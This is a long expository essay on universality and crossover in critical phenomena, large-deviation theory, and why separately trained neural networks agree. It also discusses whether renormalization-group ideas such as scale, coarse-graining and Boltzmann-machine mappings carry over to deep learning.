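An experimenter who took data only between t = 0.01 and t = 0.1 would see something close to Heisenberg behaviour, perhaps with a slight drift at the lower end, and would find that the susceptibility grows as t^(−1.40). Nearer the critical point, the exponent is the Ising value of 1.24. If she extrapolated from t = 0.01 to t = 0.0001, she would predict a 620-fold increase, but the real increase is about 340-fold, on the crude assumption that the exponent switches abruptly at t*. More measurements above t = 0.01 would not help, for the same reason that more X-rays from one hospital do not show how a model performs at another. The anisotropy also shifts the critical temperature by a fraction of the same order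 as t*, so she might look for the transition at slightly the wrong temperature.

Sample size can also hide the crossover. An anisotropy of 0.001 grows to 1 when lengths increase by a factor of 0.001^(−1/1.790), or about 47. A simulation of a block thirty spins wide would therefore show mostly Heisenberg behaviour, even at the critical temperature. *Criticality and Energy Landscapes in Spin Glasses* (2016) describes how "echoes" of the Heisenberg fixed point can bias numerical results for such a magnet, even though the Ising fixed point eventually governs them. Weaker anisotropy delays the crossover further. For a related two-dimensional model, *Criticality of the O(2) model with cubic anisotropies from nonperturbative renormalization* (2019) finds that the crossover length grows without limit as the anisotropy goes to zero.

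A relevant perturbation can also have little effect in practice. Most real magnets are not fully isotropic, and the spins in a cubic crystal tend to align along either its three axes or its diagonals. Theorists argued for a long time about whether this preference is relevant at the Heisenberg fixed point. Chester and colleagues settled the matter with the conformal bootstrap, a method that uses consistency conditions on correlations to rule out impossible values of the exponents. They showed that the cubic preference does grow, with an exponent of at least 0.009, and the simulations they cite put it at 0.013. At that rate, the preference strengthens by only about a quarter between the spacing of atoms and the width of a crystal several centimetres across, a factor of 10⁸ in length. The fixed point that finally takes over also has almost the same exponents. Its ν differs by about 0.0003, much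 less than the usual experimental error, so measurements are unlikely to reveal that the Heisenberg exponents are strictly wrong for a cubic magnet.

### Typical and rare fluctuations

Crossover arises when a system gets closer to a critical point than the data do. A different gap in what universality predicts appears even in the central limit theorem, where the flow to the fixed point is exact and nothing relevant has been left out. An example compares three means, each taken over 100 independent values. The first uses fair coin tosses scored as +1 or −1, the second uses normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the third uses exponential waiting times with average 1, after subtracting 1 from each. All three means have the same variance. The table gives the probability that each mean is at least as large as a given value.

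| Value | Coins | Normal variables | Waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.184 | 0.159 | 0.158 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.8 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The three probabilities nearly agree at 0.1, which is one standard deviation. The coins' probability is a little higher, mainly because their mean can take only certain values. At 1, which requires every coin to come up heads, the normal variables are about ten million times likelier than the coins to reach it, and the waiting times are more than two hundred million times likelier than the normal variables.

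The central limit theorem concerns deviations whose size shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of variables. As *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains, it does not give the rate at which the chance of a fixed deviation falls as n grows. Large-deviation theory does. It writes the chance of a mean near a as

P ≈ e^(−nI(a))

where I(a) is called the rate function. The approximation ignores factors that vary more slowly than exponentially with n. For independent variables, a theorem that the Swedish statistician Harald Cramér published in 1938 gives

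I(a) = max over k of [ka − ln E(e^(kX))]

*An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Cramér came to the subject through the distribution of insurance claims. His formula for the rate function uses the logarithm of the moment generating function, whose expansion defines the cumulants. The rate function therefore depends on all the cumulants, including those that coarse-graining shrinks.

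For normal variables the formula gives I(a) = a²/2. Touchette (2008), in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics*, derives the rate function for random bits, which becomes, when they are scored as ±1,

I(a) = ½(1 + a) ln(1 + a) + ½(1 − a) ln(1 − a) = a²/2 + a⁴/12 + …

The first term is the same as for normal variables, and the second comes from the coin's excess kurtosis of −2. With n = 100 and a = 0.1, the second term changes the exponent nI(a) by less than 0.001. At a = 1, the full rate function is ln 2, or 0.693, compared with 0.5 for the normal variables. Multiplying the difference by 100 gives 19.3, so the exponential factors differ by a factor of e^19.3, or about 240 million. The normal probability also contains factors that vary more slowly than the exponential, and these reduce the ratio to the ten million in the table. The coins need no such correction, because e^(−100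 ln 2) is exactly the chance of 100 heads.

For the waiting times, the normal approximation errs in the opposite direction. Their rate function is a − ln(1 + a), which is only 0.307 at a = 1. Touchette notes that it has the normal form close to the average, while large positive fluctuations of the mean have an exponential distribution, like the individual waiting times.

Averaging over more variables makes the disagreement worse, even though the distributions of typical fluctuations come closer together. For 1,000 coins and 1,000 normal variables, the chances of a mean of at least 1 differ by a factor of about 10⁸². The kurtosis of the rescaled sum shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but as n grows, a fixed deviation of the mean lies more standard deviations out, where the remaining kurtosis has a growing effect.

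### How physicists anticipate the exceptions

Crossover seldom surprises physicists, because they can often work out in advance what might cause it. They sort every possible change to a magnet by how it behaves when the moments are rotated. Hasenbusch and Vicari calculated growth rates for the simplest kinds of anisotropy, which have the largest effects, in *Anisotropic perturbations in three-dimensional O(N)-symmetric vector models* (2011). Only a few changes to a uniform magnet are relevant at the Heisenberg fixed point. The values below come from Chester and colleagues, except the one for the third harmonic, which comes from Calabrese and Parruccini.

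| Change | Exponent λ | Growth when length increases tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | 2.481 | 300 |
| Easy axis or easy plane | 1.790 | 62 |
| Temperature | 1.405 | 25 |
| Third harmonic: energy from products of three moment components | 0.957 | 9 |
| Cubic preference | 0.013 | 1.03 |

Calabrese and Parruccini leave out more complicated anisotropies because theorists generally regard them as irrelevant.

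Symmetry then removes entries from the list. In a cubic crystal the three axes are equivalent, so no single one can be the easy axis unless something, such as squeezing the crystal, makes it different. If reversing all the moments leaves the energy unchanged, the energy cannot contain products of three components. Impurities need a separate check, and whether they matter depends on the universality class. Chester and colleagues state that random disorder is irrelevant in the Heisenberg class, while Pelissetto and Vicari discuss diluted Ising magnets whose exponents differ from those of pure ones. A few foreign atoms in an easy-axis magnet might therefore start to matter only after the magnet has crossed over to Ising behaviour.

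An experimenter still has to measure the strength of each perturbation that symmetry allows. For an easy axis, she can find the strength g by comparing the energy needed to turn the moments away from the axis with the coupling between neighbours. She can then use the exponent φ to convert g into a temperature, t*. To use the Heisenberg exponents down to t = 0.001, she needs g to be well below 0.001^1.274, or about 0.00015. This is only an estimate, since the formula for t* leaves out a numerical factor of order one, but she can make it without taking any data near the critical point.

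Such an estimate requires knowing which fixed point governs the data so far, what can drive the system away from it and how fast, how strong each of these influences is in the sample, and how far the new conditions are from the old ones on a scale that the theory supplies. Predicting rare fluctuations also requires knowing the distribution of a single variable, including its tails. The coin and the normal variable are both symmetric about zero and flow to the same fixed point, but how often 100 of them will average 1 depends on that distribution.

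## Agreement by loss of detail and agreement by shared causes

The clocks in a railway station agree because they all receive the same time signal. If the signal fails, each clock runs at its own slightly wrong rate, and after a few months they disagree. Sums of coin tosses and sums of Geiger-counter waiting times agree for a different reason. Nothing connects the coins to the counter, but both sums approach a bell curve because adding many values removes most of the difference between the original distributions.

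Measuring how closely systems match cannot distinguish these two kinds of agreement, but they support different predictions. The bell curve will also describe sums of a third quantity that nobody has examined, as long as its values are independent and have a finite variance. We can use the station clocks to predict what another clock shows only if that clock also receives the signal.

### Do irrelevant details explain universality?

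The philosopher Robert Batterman has argued since 2000 that physicists explain universality by showing that most details make no difference. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Batterman and Rice apply this idea to highly simplified models. They reject "common features accounts", according to which a model explains a real system's behaviour because it gets some part of that system right, such as its causal mechanism.

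Batterman and Rice's main example is a lattice gas, in which particles move along the lines of a hexagonal grid according to a simple updating rule. No real fluid is built like this, but when averaged over many cells, the gas flows through a pipe with the same parabolic profile as a real fluid in smooth flow. The lattice gas and the fluid share locality, conservation laws and symmetry, but Batterman and Rice think that a list of common features leaves three questions open: why the behaviour requires these features, why the other details do not matter, and why such different systems share the features at all. They answer these questions by coarse-graining the whole space of possible systems and seeing which ones reach the same fixed point.

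Marc Lange objects in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* (2015) that if the lattice gas explains water because both belong to one universality class, then water should equally explain the lattice gas, but scientists never argue in that direction. He also points out that flowing to a given fixed point is itself a feature all members of the class share, so the new account risks becoming the one it was meant to replace. He also holds that an explanation that appeals to a symmetry is not incomplete merely because it leaves open why the symmetry holds.

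*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that they set out to explain a pattern across many systems, not the behaviour of one fluid. On this reading, the lattice gas is part of the pattern, so the question of whether it explains water or water explains it does not arise. The paper also argues that without the renormalization group, nobody could tell whether the match between the lattice gas and the fluid was a coincidence, or how far an engineer could rely on it.

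Lange seems right that common features explain part of the agreement. Wilson's formula for the exponent η contains the dimension of space and the number of components of the order parameter, which all members of a class share. But a list of common features would not have been enough to find the formula. Hydrogen, carbon dioxide and iron fluoride are all three-dimensional, but they also all consist of atoms and were all measured on Earth. The renormalization group shows that the dimension matters for the exponents and that almost nothing else does. Whether this step is the whole explanation or only part of it, a physicist needs it to predict a new case.

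Some renormalization-group calculations may not supply that step. Franklin argues in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality* that field-theoretic methods, which start from a smoothly varying quantity like Landau's magnetisation, explain universality adequately, but that real-space methods, such as grouping spins into blocks, do not. The triangular grid suggests one reason to doubt real-space methods, since its majority rule gives an exponent for that grid but does not show that a different grid, let alone a fluid, would reach the same fixed point. Likewise, a researcher who managed to coarse-grain one neural network would still have to show that other networks reach the same fixed point.

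The word "universality" can obscure the difference between agreement by loss of detail and agreement by shared causes. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* contrasts the search for common causes with the construction of minimal models, and defines a universality class as a set of systems that behave similarly despite physical differences, which may be drastic. This definition omits the flow to a fixed point. Under it, any set of networks that agree would be a universality class, and so would the station clocks if they had different mechanisms.

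### Common causes and convergent evolution

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, gave the standard account of the other kind of agreement in the 1950s. If two events A and B occur together more often than chance would suggest, and neither causes the other, then according to Reichenbach they have a common cause C. Once we know whether C occurred, A tells us nothing more about B:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

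and the same holds when C is absent.

Suppose that one X-ray in ten is blurred. Two models each misread 80 per cent of the blurred images and 2 per cent of the sharp ones, and within each group their errors are independent. Each model is then wrong on 9.8 per cent of all images. Both are wrong on 6.4 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent if their errors were independent across all images, because both tend to misread the blurred ones. Someone who saw only the models' answers might think that one had copied the other.

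Simon and colleagues offer analogies for both kinds of agreement in one footnote. They cite the renormalization group, under which most details "wash out", and convergent evolution, in which species that face similar problems arrive at similar solutions after many generations. In convergent evolution, the shared problem is the common cause. Sharks and dolphins have streamlined bodies because both have to move fast through water, but their remaining differences do not shrink at larger scales.

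Convergent evolution also shows that lineages under the same selection pressure can agree in the features it acts on and differ in others. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, and in both a lens focuses an image on a sheet of light-sensitive cells. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run in front of those cells and leave through a hole, which creates a blind spot. Octopuses have no such blind spot because their fibres run behind the cells. Selection favoured a sharp image but allowed different wiring. By analogy, we should expect separately trained networks to agree most reliably on what their objective rewards.

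Biologists distinguish convergence from similarity due to common descent, and the same distinction applies to networks. If two companies fine-tune the same trained weights for different uses, the resulting models may agree because they inherited the same quirks. Their agreement is much weaker evidence about what training in general produces than agreement between two models that started from unrelated random weights.

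### What many networks have in common

Simon and colleagues argue that if the mechanisms inside large models are universal, behaviour shared by many systems should depend mainly on what all of them have in common. A theorist could then describe that behaviour more simply than any one model could be described. The researchers also suggest that if a network's internal structure mostly reflects the structure of its data, people who study networks may really be studying the data and the processes that generated it.

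This is close to John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, which compares many cases of a phenomenon and looks for the circumstance present in all of them. The method works well when the cases have little else in common, but large networks share a lot. Their makers nearly all use gradient-based training, choose from a few families of architecture and collect data from overlapping parts of the internet. The argument rules out whatever differs between the agreeing models, such as the seed, but leaves many possible causes, including the training distribution. It gives some reason to expect that another model trained on similar data will behave similarly, but none to expect the agreement to last when the data change. If the data caused the agreement, there is some reason to doubt that it will last.

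Simon and colleagues mention several possible mechanisms, which fall on different sides of the distinction. One is the law of large numbers in networks whose internal units have random, untrained weights. With m units, the similarity that such a network assigns to two inputs x and x′ is an average,

K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wᵢ·x′)

where wᵢ holds the random weights of unit i and φ turns the unit's total input into its activation. Two networks with separately drawn weights have different averages, but under mild conditions the typical difference shrinks as 1/√m. With 10,000 units it is a tenth of what it is with 100. This is a real case of agreement by loss of detail. It is also a limited one, since these units learn nothing, and the value that both networks approach still depends on the distribution of their random weights.

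In deep linear networks, which contain no φ, theorists have instead derived the agreement from the training method's bias towards certain solutions. For more varied and realistic settings, Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that the agreement may come from structure that different datasets share. For example, many kinds of images and sounds have power-law spectra, and word frequencies follow a power law in many languages. Both the training method's bias and the regularity in the data are shared causes.

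They caution that nobody knows the full range of settings in which representations converge, or to what extent they do, and that recent work has found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure of similarity. They list the question of what the "representation universality classes" are among the field's open problems. They write that a precise answer would give researchers confidence that a theory developed for one model also applies to many others.

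### Finding the cause by intervention

Researchers can test for a shared cause by removing it. To find out why two X-ray models agree, they can train more pairs, making the two models in each new pair differ in one more respect, and compare every pair on the same test images. The figures below are invented.

| What differs between the two models | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Seed only | 96% |
| Seed and architecture | 95% |
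| Seed and objective | 93% |
| Seed and training hospital | 78% |

The first row is the baseline, since even two runs of the same program do not match perfectly. Changing the architecture hardly affects agreement here, but changing the data removes much of it, so the models agreed largely because they had learned from the same hospital's images. Because the cause of agreement may differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the experimenter has to repeat the comparison on images from elsewhere to find out whether the models agree on those too.

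Accuracy complicates the comparison, because two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time must agree on at least 90 per cent of the images, even if they have nothing else in common. A fall in agreement may therefore mean only that one of the new models is less accurate. It helps to check separately whether the models make the same mistake on the images they both get wrong.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss causes that are each sufficient on their own. If either the shared data or the shared objective would produce the agreement by itself, changing only one leaves the agreement intact, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that neither matters. She would have to change both together to see their effect.

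The size of each change also matters. Simon and colleagues describe diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Models with quite different architectures produced nearly identical images from the same starting noise, so the particular architecture can't be the main reason for the match. They also cite studies in which representations stayed similar across two large image collections, ImageNet and Places-365. This is a mild change of data because people took and selected the photographs in both, so any cause common to most human photography would still be present.

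The simulations by Blöte and colleagues were a similar test. The Ising exponents stayed the same when they changed the interactions and the spins, but would have changed with the dimension of space. So even agreement by loss of detail has causes that one can find by changing the conditions until the agreement fails. To recognise this kind of agreement, one has to follow how the differences between systems change with scale. In Wilson's simplified calculation, the couplings of two different materials get closer as the length scale grows. Clocks that follow a common signal do not get closer to agreement as one looks at them more coarsely. To do the same analysis for networks, one must first decide what counts as a larger scale.

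### How much evidence twenty models provide

A common cause also reduces how much we learn from asking many models the same question. Suppose that n models each make an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error has n terms from the individual models and n(n − 1) from the pairs:

variance of the average = (1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

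For k independent models it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would be worth as much as the n correlated ones:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With twenty models and a correlation of 0.6, this is 20/12.4, or about 1.6.

| Models | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 16.8 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 1.7 |

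The effective number of models never rises above 1/ρ, however many are added. Near that limit, it is better to find a model with a different source of error than to train another of the same kind.

The two X-ray models that are often wrong on blurred images have an error correlation of about 0.6. A majority vote of twenty such models is wrong on almost exactly 10 per cent of images, slightly more than the 9.8 per cent for a single model. The majority is wrong on nearly every blurred image. If the twenty models had the same error rate but independent errors, the majority would be wrong on fewer than one image in a million.

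The formula applies only to the reliability of an average and assumes that all pairs of models have the same correlation, so it is unsuitable for estimating other quantities, such as the chance that all twenty models are wrong at once. The correlation may also change under conditions different from those in which it was measured. At a hospital with a better scanner, for example, the cause of the shared errors might disappear, or another might take its place.

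Agreement among highly correlated models still helps predict how other models trained in the same way will behave. If twenty such models all classify an image as healthy, we have good reason to expect the twenty-first to do the same. But their agreement is much weaker evidence that the patient is well than twenty independent judgments would be.

### When the shared cause is the structure of the world

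The clocks stop agreeing when they lose the signal, but some causes of agreement are present almost everywhere. Astronomers in different countries agree about the date of the next eclipse because they all study the same Moon, and they will still agree next year. If networks agree because they have learned something true about the world, their agreement might extend to new conditions for the same reason.

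*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that models agree because of shared causes. It treats images and text as projections of a common underlying reality, Z, and conjectures that learning algorithms converge on a shared representation of Z, more strongly as models get larger and data and tasks more varied. On this view, a model trained on photographs of cars and another trained on sentences about cars come to resemble each other because cars give rise to both the photographs and the sentences. In the X-ray example, models that have learned how fluid in a lung absorbs radiation should still agree at a hospital that none of them was trained on data from, since the fluid absorbs radiation in the same way there. Models that rely on a mark left by one brand of scanner would have no such reason to agree.

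The forum post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests how such causes might form layers. Its author expects aliens who live under our physics to discover arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects and causal structure. If they also live and act at our scale, they should have concepts similar to solid objects, liquids, containers and tools. Only aliens who study the Earth or learn from human data should develop the concepts of apples, chairs, money and promises. Each successive group of concepts would require a more specific shared environment. Two models could therefore agree about counting in almost any setting, but about promises only where human customs apply.

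This reply answers the worry that shared causes are always local. Anyone who uses it still has to show that the cause persists in the new conditions and that the networks have captured it in a form that works there.

### What identifiability theorems prove

Identifiability theorems give conditions under which a model must recover the factors that generated its data. In a simplified case, suppose that a list z of k underlying factors, such as the size of the heart and the density of each lung, determines each X-ray x, and that one could in principle read these factors off the image. The probability of each diagnosis y is proportional to exp(v_y·z), where v_y contains the weight of each factor for that diagnosis. A standard classifier computes a representation f(x), also a list of k numbers, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(w_y·f(x)).

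With unlimited data, the usual training objective reaches its minimum only when the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones. Take the logarithm of both, and subtract the equation for one reference diagnosis from the equations for the others. The result is

W f(x) = V z

where the rows of W and V are the differences between the weights for each diagnosis and those for the reference. If there are k + 1 sufficiently varied diagnoses, W and V are square matrices with inverses, so

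f(x) = W⁻¹V z

The first classifier's representation is a linear transformation, W, of the true factors, z. A second classifier with a different architecture and seed will have its own W, but its representation is also a linear transformation of z and therefore of the first classifier's representation. The two representations agree up to a linear transformation because they share the cause z.

Simon and colleagues cite proofs of representational convergence for unsupervised, self-supervised and supervised objectives, including work on the supervised case by Reizinger and co-authors. They describe these results as holding at the global optimum of the objective and under a suitable data-generating process. The simplified case needs both conditions. If the diagnoses depended on the factors in some other way, the equation would not follow. Real training has limited data and usually stops short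 of the optimum, so the probabilities match only approximately. Suppose that W shrinks differences along some direction of the representation to a hundredth of their size. An error of 0.01 in the logarithms of the probabilities can then correspond to an error of 1 in the representation, so two classifiers can give nearly the same answers while their representations differ a good deal.

By itself, the argument also covers only the images that the training distribution can produce (its support), because the objective averages only over those images. If all the patients are adults, a classifier can reach the exact optimum whatever it does with images of children, and two optimal classifiers may disagree completely on those images. The same is true when a factor that never varies in training, such as the brand of scanner, changes later, because the training data contain no examples of that change.

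To extend the result further, we have to assume something about the function f. For example, two polynomials that agree exactly on an interval agree everywhere, but this helps little when the agreement is only approximate. Two polynomials of degree ten can differ by at most 0.001 everywhere between −1 and 1, yet differ by 262 at x = 2. Many neural networks are even less constrained, because they consist of flat pieces that can join at a new angle just outside the data.

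### Convergence on human data

Another explanation of the observed convergence is that the models have similar training data and similar biases, which would be enough to make them alike without any appeal to the structure of reality. Vision models learn from photographs that people thought worth taking, framed in the ways people like, with cameras designed for the wavelengths that human eyes can see. Language models learn from what people chose to write, often about the same things, so the two kinds of data have much in common. The networks also share inductive biases, which are tendencies to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, such as a tendency to learn simple or smooth functions.

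Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis can answer that this objection concerns today's narrow datasets, and that models also trained on satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would converge more widely. They may be right, but people also chose what to measure for those datasets and at what resolution, so a larger collection would still not be a neutral sample of the world. A network trained only on galaxy simulations might organise its inputs in a way that has no counterpart in a network trained on household photographs, even though both datasets reflect the same physical world.

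Both explanations predict that models trained on human photographs and human text will resemble each other, so current evidence does not distinguish between them well. Their predictions differ more for data that people have not selected. One could train one network on years of footage from an unattended camera on the sea floor and another on holiday photographs, then compare them using test images of objects that appear in both datasets. The Platonic hypothesis predicts substantial similarity once both networks are large and their data is varied enough. If the similarity stayed low while networks trained on two sets of holiday photographs matched closely, human selection would be the better explanation for much of the convergence seen so far.

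For predicting behaviour in new conditions, however, whether the shared cause will persist matters more than whether it is physical or cultural. A model that has learned how people write about money, a human convention, will find the same convention in next year's newspapers. The absorption of X-rays by bone is a fact of physics, but a model trained on one hospital's images may have relied instead on the scanner's mark, which may be absent from other hospitals' images.

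## What could serve as scale and coarse-graining in a neural network

In a magnet, distance determines how to form the blocks and how to rescale afterwards. Neural networks have no agreed counterpart to distance. In the simplest architectures, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, so no two units are closer than any others. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each word can draw directly on any earlier word, however far back. The pixels of an X-ray have neighbours, but the entries in a patient's record (age, temperature, blood pressure) do not.

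Harold Erbin and co-authors, who study networks with the methods of quantum field theory, make a similar point about locality. Inputs can be lists of anything, so the usual notions of distance may not apply to them, though Erbin's group suggests that the renormalization group could itself provide a substitute. Rescaling is also difficult. A physicist knows how a field or an energy changes when the unit of length doubles, but the numbers in a network have no units. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues write in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) that the principles for rescaling them are still unknown.

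### Several candidate scales

Greenspan and colleagues want to use renormalization for interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. They do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense used in physics, and they discuss several possible scales without choosing one.

| Candidate scale | What a coarser description keeps |
|---|---|
| Noise level in an image generator | overall composition, but not texture |
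| Length of a stretch of text | topic and speaker, but not grammar |
| Strength of the patterns in a similarity measure | the few strongest patterns |
| Number of features an analyst allows | "scientist", but not "Einstein" or "Turing" |
| Depth in the network | whatever later layers still represent |

The clearest case is the noise level in diffusion models. Adding noise to a photograph hides the fine detail first. A photograph can be split into waves with k cycles across its width. The variance of these waves falls roughly as A/k², where A is a constant, while the added noise has the same variance σ² at every k. The noise therefore hides waves with A/k² < σ², which means k > √A/σ. Doubling σ doubles the size of the smallest visible detail, so the noise level behaves like a length. This holds only because photographs have this spectrum. If every wave had the same variance, they would all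 disappear into the noise at the same noise level.

Greenspan and colleagues regard even this parallel as incomplete. A diffusion model learns to reverse the noising of individual samples, whereas a magnet's flow describes how an equilibrium distribution changes with scale. Language models are a harder case because nobody trains them to coarse-grain text. They seem to track slowly changing features, such as topic and emotional tone, alongside the grammar of the current sentence, but ordering features by how slowly they change need not match ranking patterns in the network's activations by strength.

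The fourth candidate for scale is the dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a learned dictionary. A small dictionary may have one feature for scientists, which splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as the dictionary grows. The analyst chooses this scale, and it may or may not correspond to how the network organises its computation.

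Greenspan and colleagues treat width, learning rate and the amount of training data as control parameters rather than scales in this sense, more like a magnet's temperature than the width of a block. They expect that a single natural scale, if networks have one, would combine several of the candidates. They add that the exact choice may not matter much, since in physics many different coarse-graining schemes lead to the same large-scale theory.

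### What discarded detail can still do

A coarse description is useful for safety only if the discarded detail cannot upset it. Greenspan and colleagues therefore want a bound. Choose an observable X, such as a model's score on a task or its tendency to deceive, and divide the network's internal variables into those kept, s, and those discarded, t. The aim is to show that

|X(s, t) − X(s, 0)| ≤ ε

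for every disturbance confined to the discarded variables, including rare and potentially catastrophic ones. Present tools, in their view, cannot give guarantees about what they miss.

An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose that the X-ray model's log-odds of pneumonia are X = s + 20t, where t responds to a mark left by the scanner. At the training hospital t never exceeds 0.001 in size, so dropping it changes X by at most 0.02. An analyst who ranks variables by how much they vary in the training data would put t near the bottom. At another hospital t might be 0.1, which changes X by 2 and multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about seven. The bound of 0.02 held only for the range of t at the training hospital. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic bound is within reach and would ideally like a strict one, but a probabilistic bound has the same limitation if it averages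 over the training distribution. They also list dangerously irrelevant features among the possible failures. Such features shrink under coarse-graining but still decide large-scale behaviour.

They see no fundamental reason why networks should have fixed points. If networks do have them, it is unclear how close a model must be to one to belong to its class, or whether further training would move the model away. They expect that coarse-graining a network indefinitely would leave only meaningless noise, so they propose stopping at the scale at which one measures the chosen observable. They suggest testing for something like universality by making small changes to the data, the initial weights or the architecture. If it holds, the main features and their order of importance should change only slightly.

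### Depth and the Boltzmann machine dispute

Depth is the oldest of these candidates. Early layers of an image network typically respond to edges and later layers to larger shapes, which looks like coarse-graining. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, claimed that the correspondence is exact for one kind of network.

Their networks consist of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each has visible units v, which hold the data, and hidden units h. Every unit is either +1 or −1. The machine assigns each joint arrangement a probability proportional to exp(−E(v, h)), where E contains a weight for every visible–hidden pair but none for pairs within a layer. Training adjusts the weights until the arrangements that occur in the data have high probability. The hidden units' values can then serve as data for a second machine, and so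 on.

Kadanoff had devised a renormalization scheme that looks similar. If H(v) is a magnet's energy divided by kT, one couples its spins v to a smaller number of new spins h through some function T(v, h), and sums over the old ones:

exp(−H′(h)) = Σ_v exp(T(v, h) − H(v))

This preserves the magnet's total free energy exactly if Σ_h exp(T(v, h)) = 1 for every v. Mehta and Schwab set T = H − E. The right side then becomes Σ_v exp(−E(v, h)), which is the machine's distribution over its hidden units, apart from a constant factor. The condition for preserving the free energy becomes Σ_h exp(−E(v, h)) = exp(−H(v)), which means that the machine must reproduce the data's distribution perfectly.

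They also trained a stack of these machines on simulated 40 × 40 Ising magnets slightly above the critical temperature, with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. Each hidden unit came to depend on a local patch of spins, and the patches grew larger from layer to layer. The training did not specify which spins were neighbours, but a penalty on the weights encouraged each unit to use few connections. The strongest correlations in an Ising magnet are between nearby spins, so locality in the data probably accounts for much of the result. The 25 units in the top layer were enough to reconstruct the rough appearance of individual samples. They did not measure a critical exponent or follow the couplings towards a fixed point.

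Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, objected that renormalization has little to do with unsupervised learning, in which a network looks for patterns without being told what they are for. A physicist decides beforehand which large-scale quantities to preserve. Predicting whether a liquid will burn someone's finger, for example, requires its temperature but not the positions of its 10²³ particles. Without such a target, they argue, no reduced description is more natural than another, and a model fitted to data does not in general define a renormalization flow. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, replied that the criticism, including a counterexample in the paper's first version, rested on a misunderstanding of Kadanoff's procedure.

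The algebra of the mapping is correct, but an "exact" mapping in this sense doesn't guarantee that the new spins carry any information about the old ones. Suppose the new spins are M coin tosses unrelated to the magnet. Then exp(T) is 2^(−M) for every arrangement, its sum over h is 1, and the scheme still preserves the free energy. Physicists avoid this by choosing a T that makes each new spin depend on its own block of old spins. A Boltzmann machine that fits a magnet well avoids it too, because its visible units influence each other only through the hidden ones, which must therefore carry all the correlations in the data. But these include the short-range correlations, which coarse-graining is supposed to remove. Mehta and Schwab acknowledge another obstacle, which is that physicists usually apply the renormalization group to systems with many symmetries, while data for deep learning often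 have little such structure.

Lin and colleagues give an example in which relevance is well defined. They describe a class of images by an energy function

H = ∫ [y₀B² + y₁|∇B|² + y₂(∇²B)² + …]

where B is the brightness at each point and the numbers y₀, y₁, y₂ determine how the images typically look. Coarse-graining into blocks b pixels wide multiplies yᵢ by b^(2 − 2i). With blocks eight pixels wide, y₀ grows 64-fold, y₁ stays the same and y₂ falls to 1/64 of its value. A classifier can therefore work from the coarse images if the classes differ in y₀ or y₁. If they differ only in y₂, as two kinds of tissue with different fine texture might, coarse-graining removes most of the evidence the classifier needs. In this example the scale is distance in the image. Depth would be the same scale only if each layer of the network happened to average over larger blocks.

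Treating depth as scale also poses a general difficulty in trained networks. Renormalization applies the same operation at each step, so it makes sense to ask where repeating it leads. In a trained network, the operation changes from layer to layer because the weights differ. This difficulty does not arise before training, when the weights of every layer are drawn from the same random distribution.

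### Very wide networks before training

In a fully connected network with n units in each layer, each unit adds up weighted signals from the previous layer to get its preactivation z, then passes on φ(z), where φ is the activation function. Common choices of φ are tanh, which levels off at −1 and +1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The programmer draws each weight independently with mean zero and variance C/n, where the factor 1/n keeps the sum from growing with the width. Below, "weight variance" means C.

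The kernel K(x, x′) measures how similarly an untrained network responds to two inputs. Here it is the average of z(x)z(x′) over all random choices of weights. K(x, x) measures the typical size of the response to one input.

As n grows, the preactivations become Gaussian. If the weights are Gaussian, then for any fixed activity in the layer before, z is a sum of Gaussian variables and so is Gaussian itself. Its variance is C times the average of φ² over that layer's n units, and with many units this average hardly varies from one seed to another. If the weights have some other distribution, the central limit theorem gives the same result in every layer but the first, which sums over the inputs, whose number does not grow with n. The kernel then determines the whole distribution, and each layer's kernel follows from the one before:

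K′(x, x′) = C · E[φ(u)φ(u′)] + C_b

Here u and u′ are Gaussian variables with variances and covariance given by K, and C_b is the variance of the biases, the random constants that many networks add to each sum. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida (2021) treat the change from layer to layer as a renormalization group flow. As in such a flow, each step averages over one layer's variables and leaves a distribution of the same form with new parameters. However, the number of variables need not fall, and no length changes.

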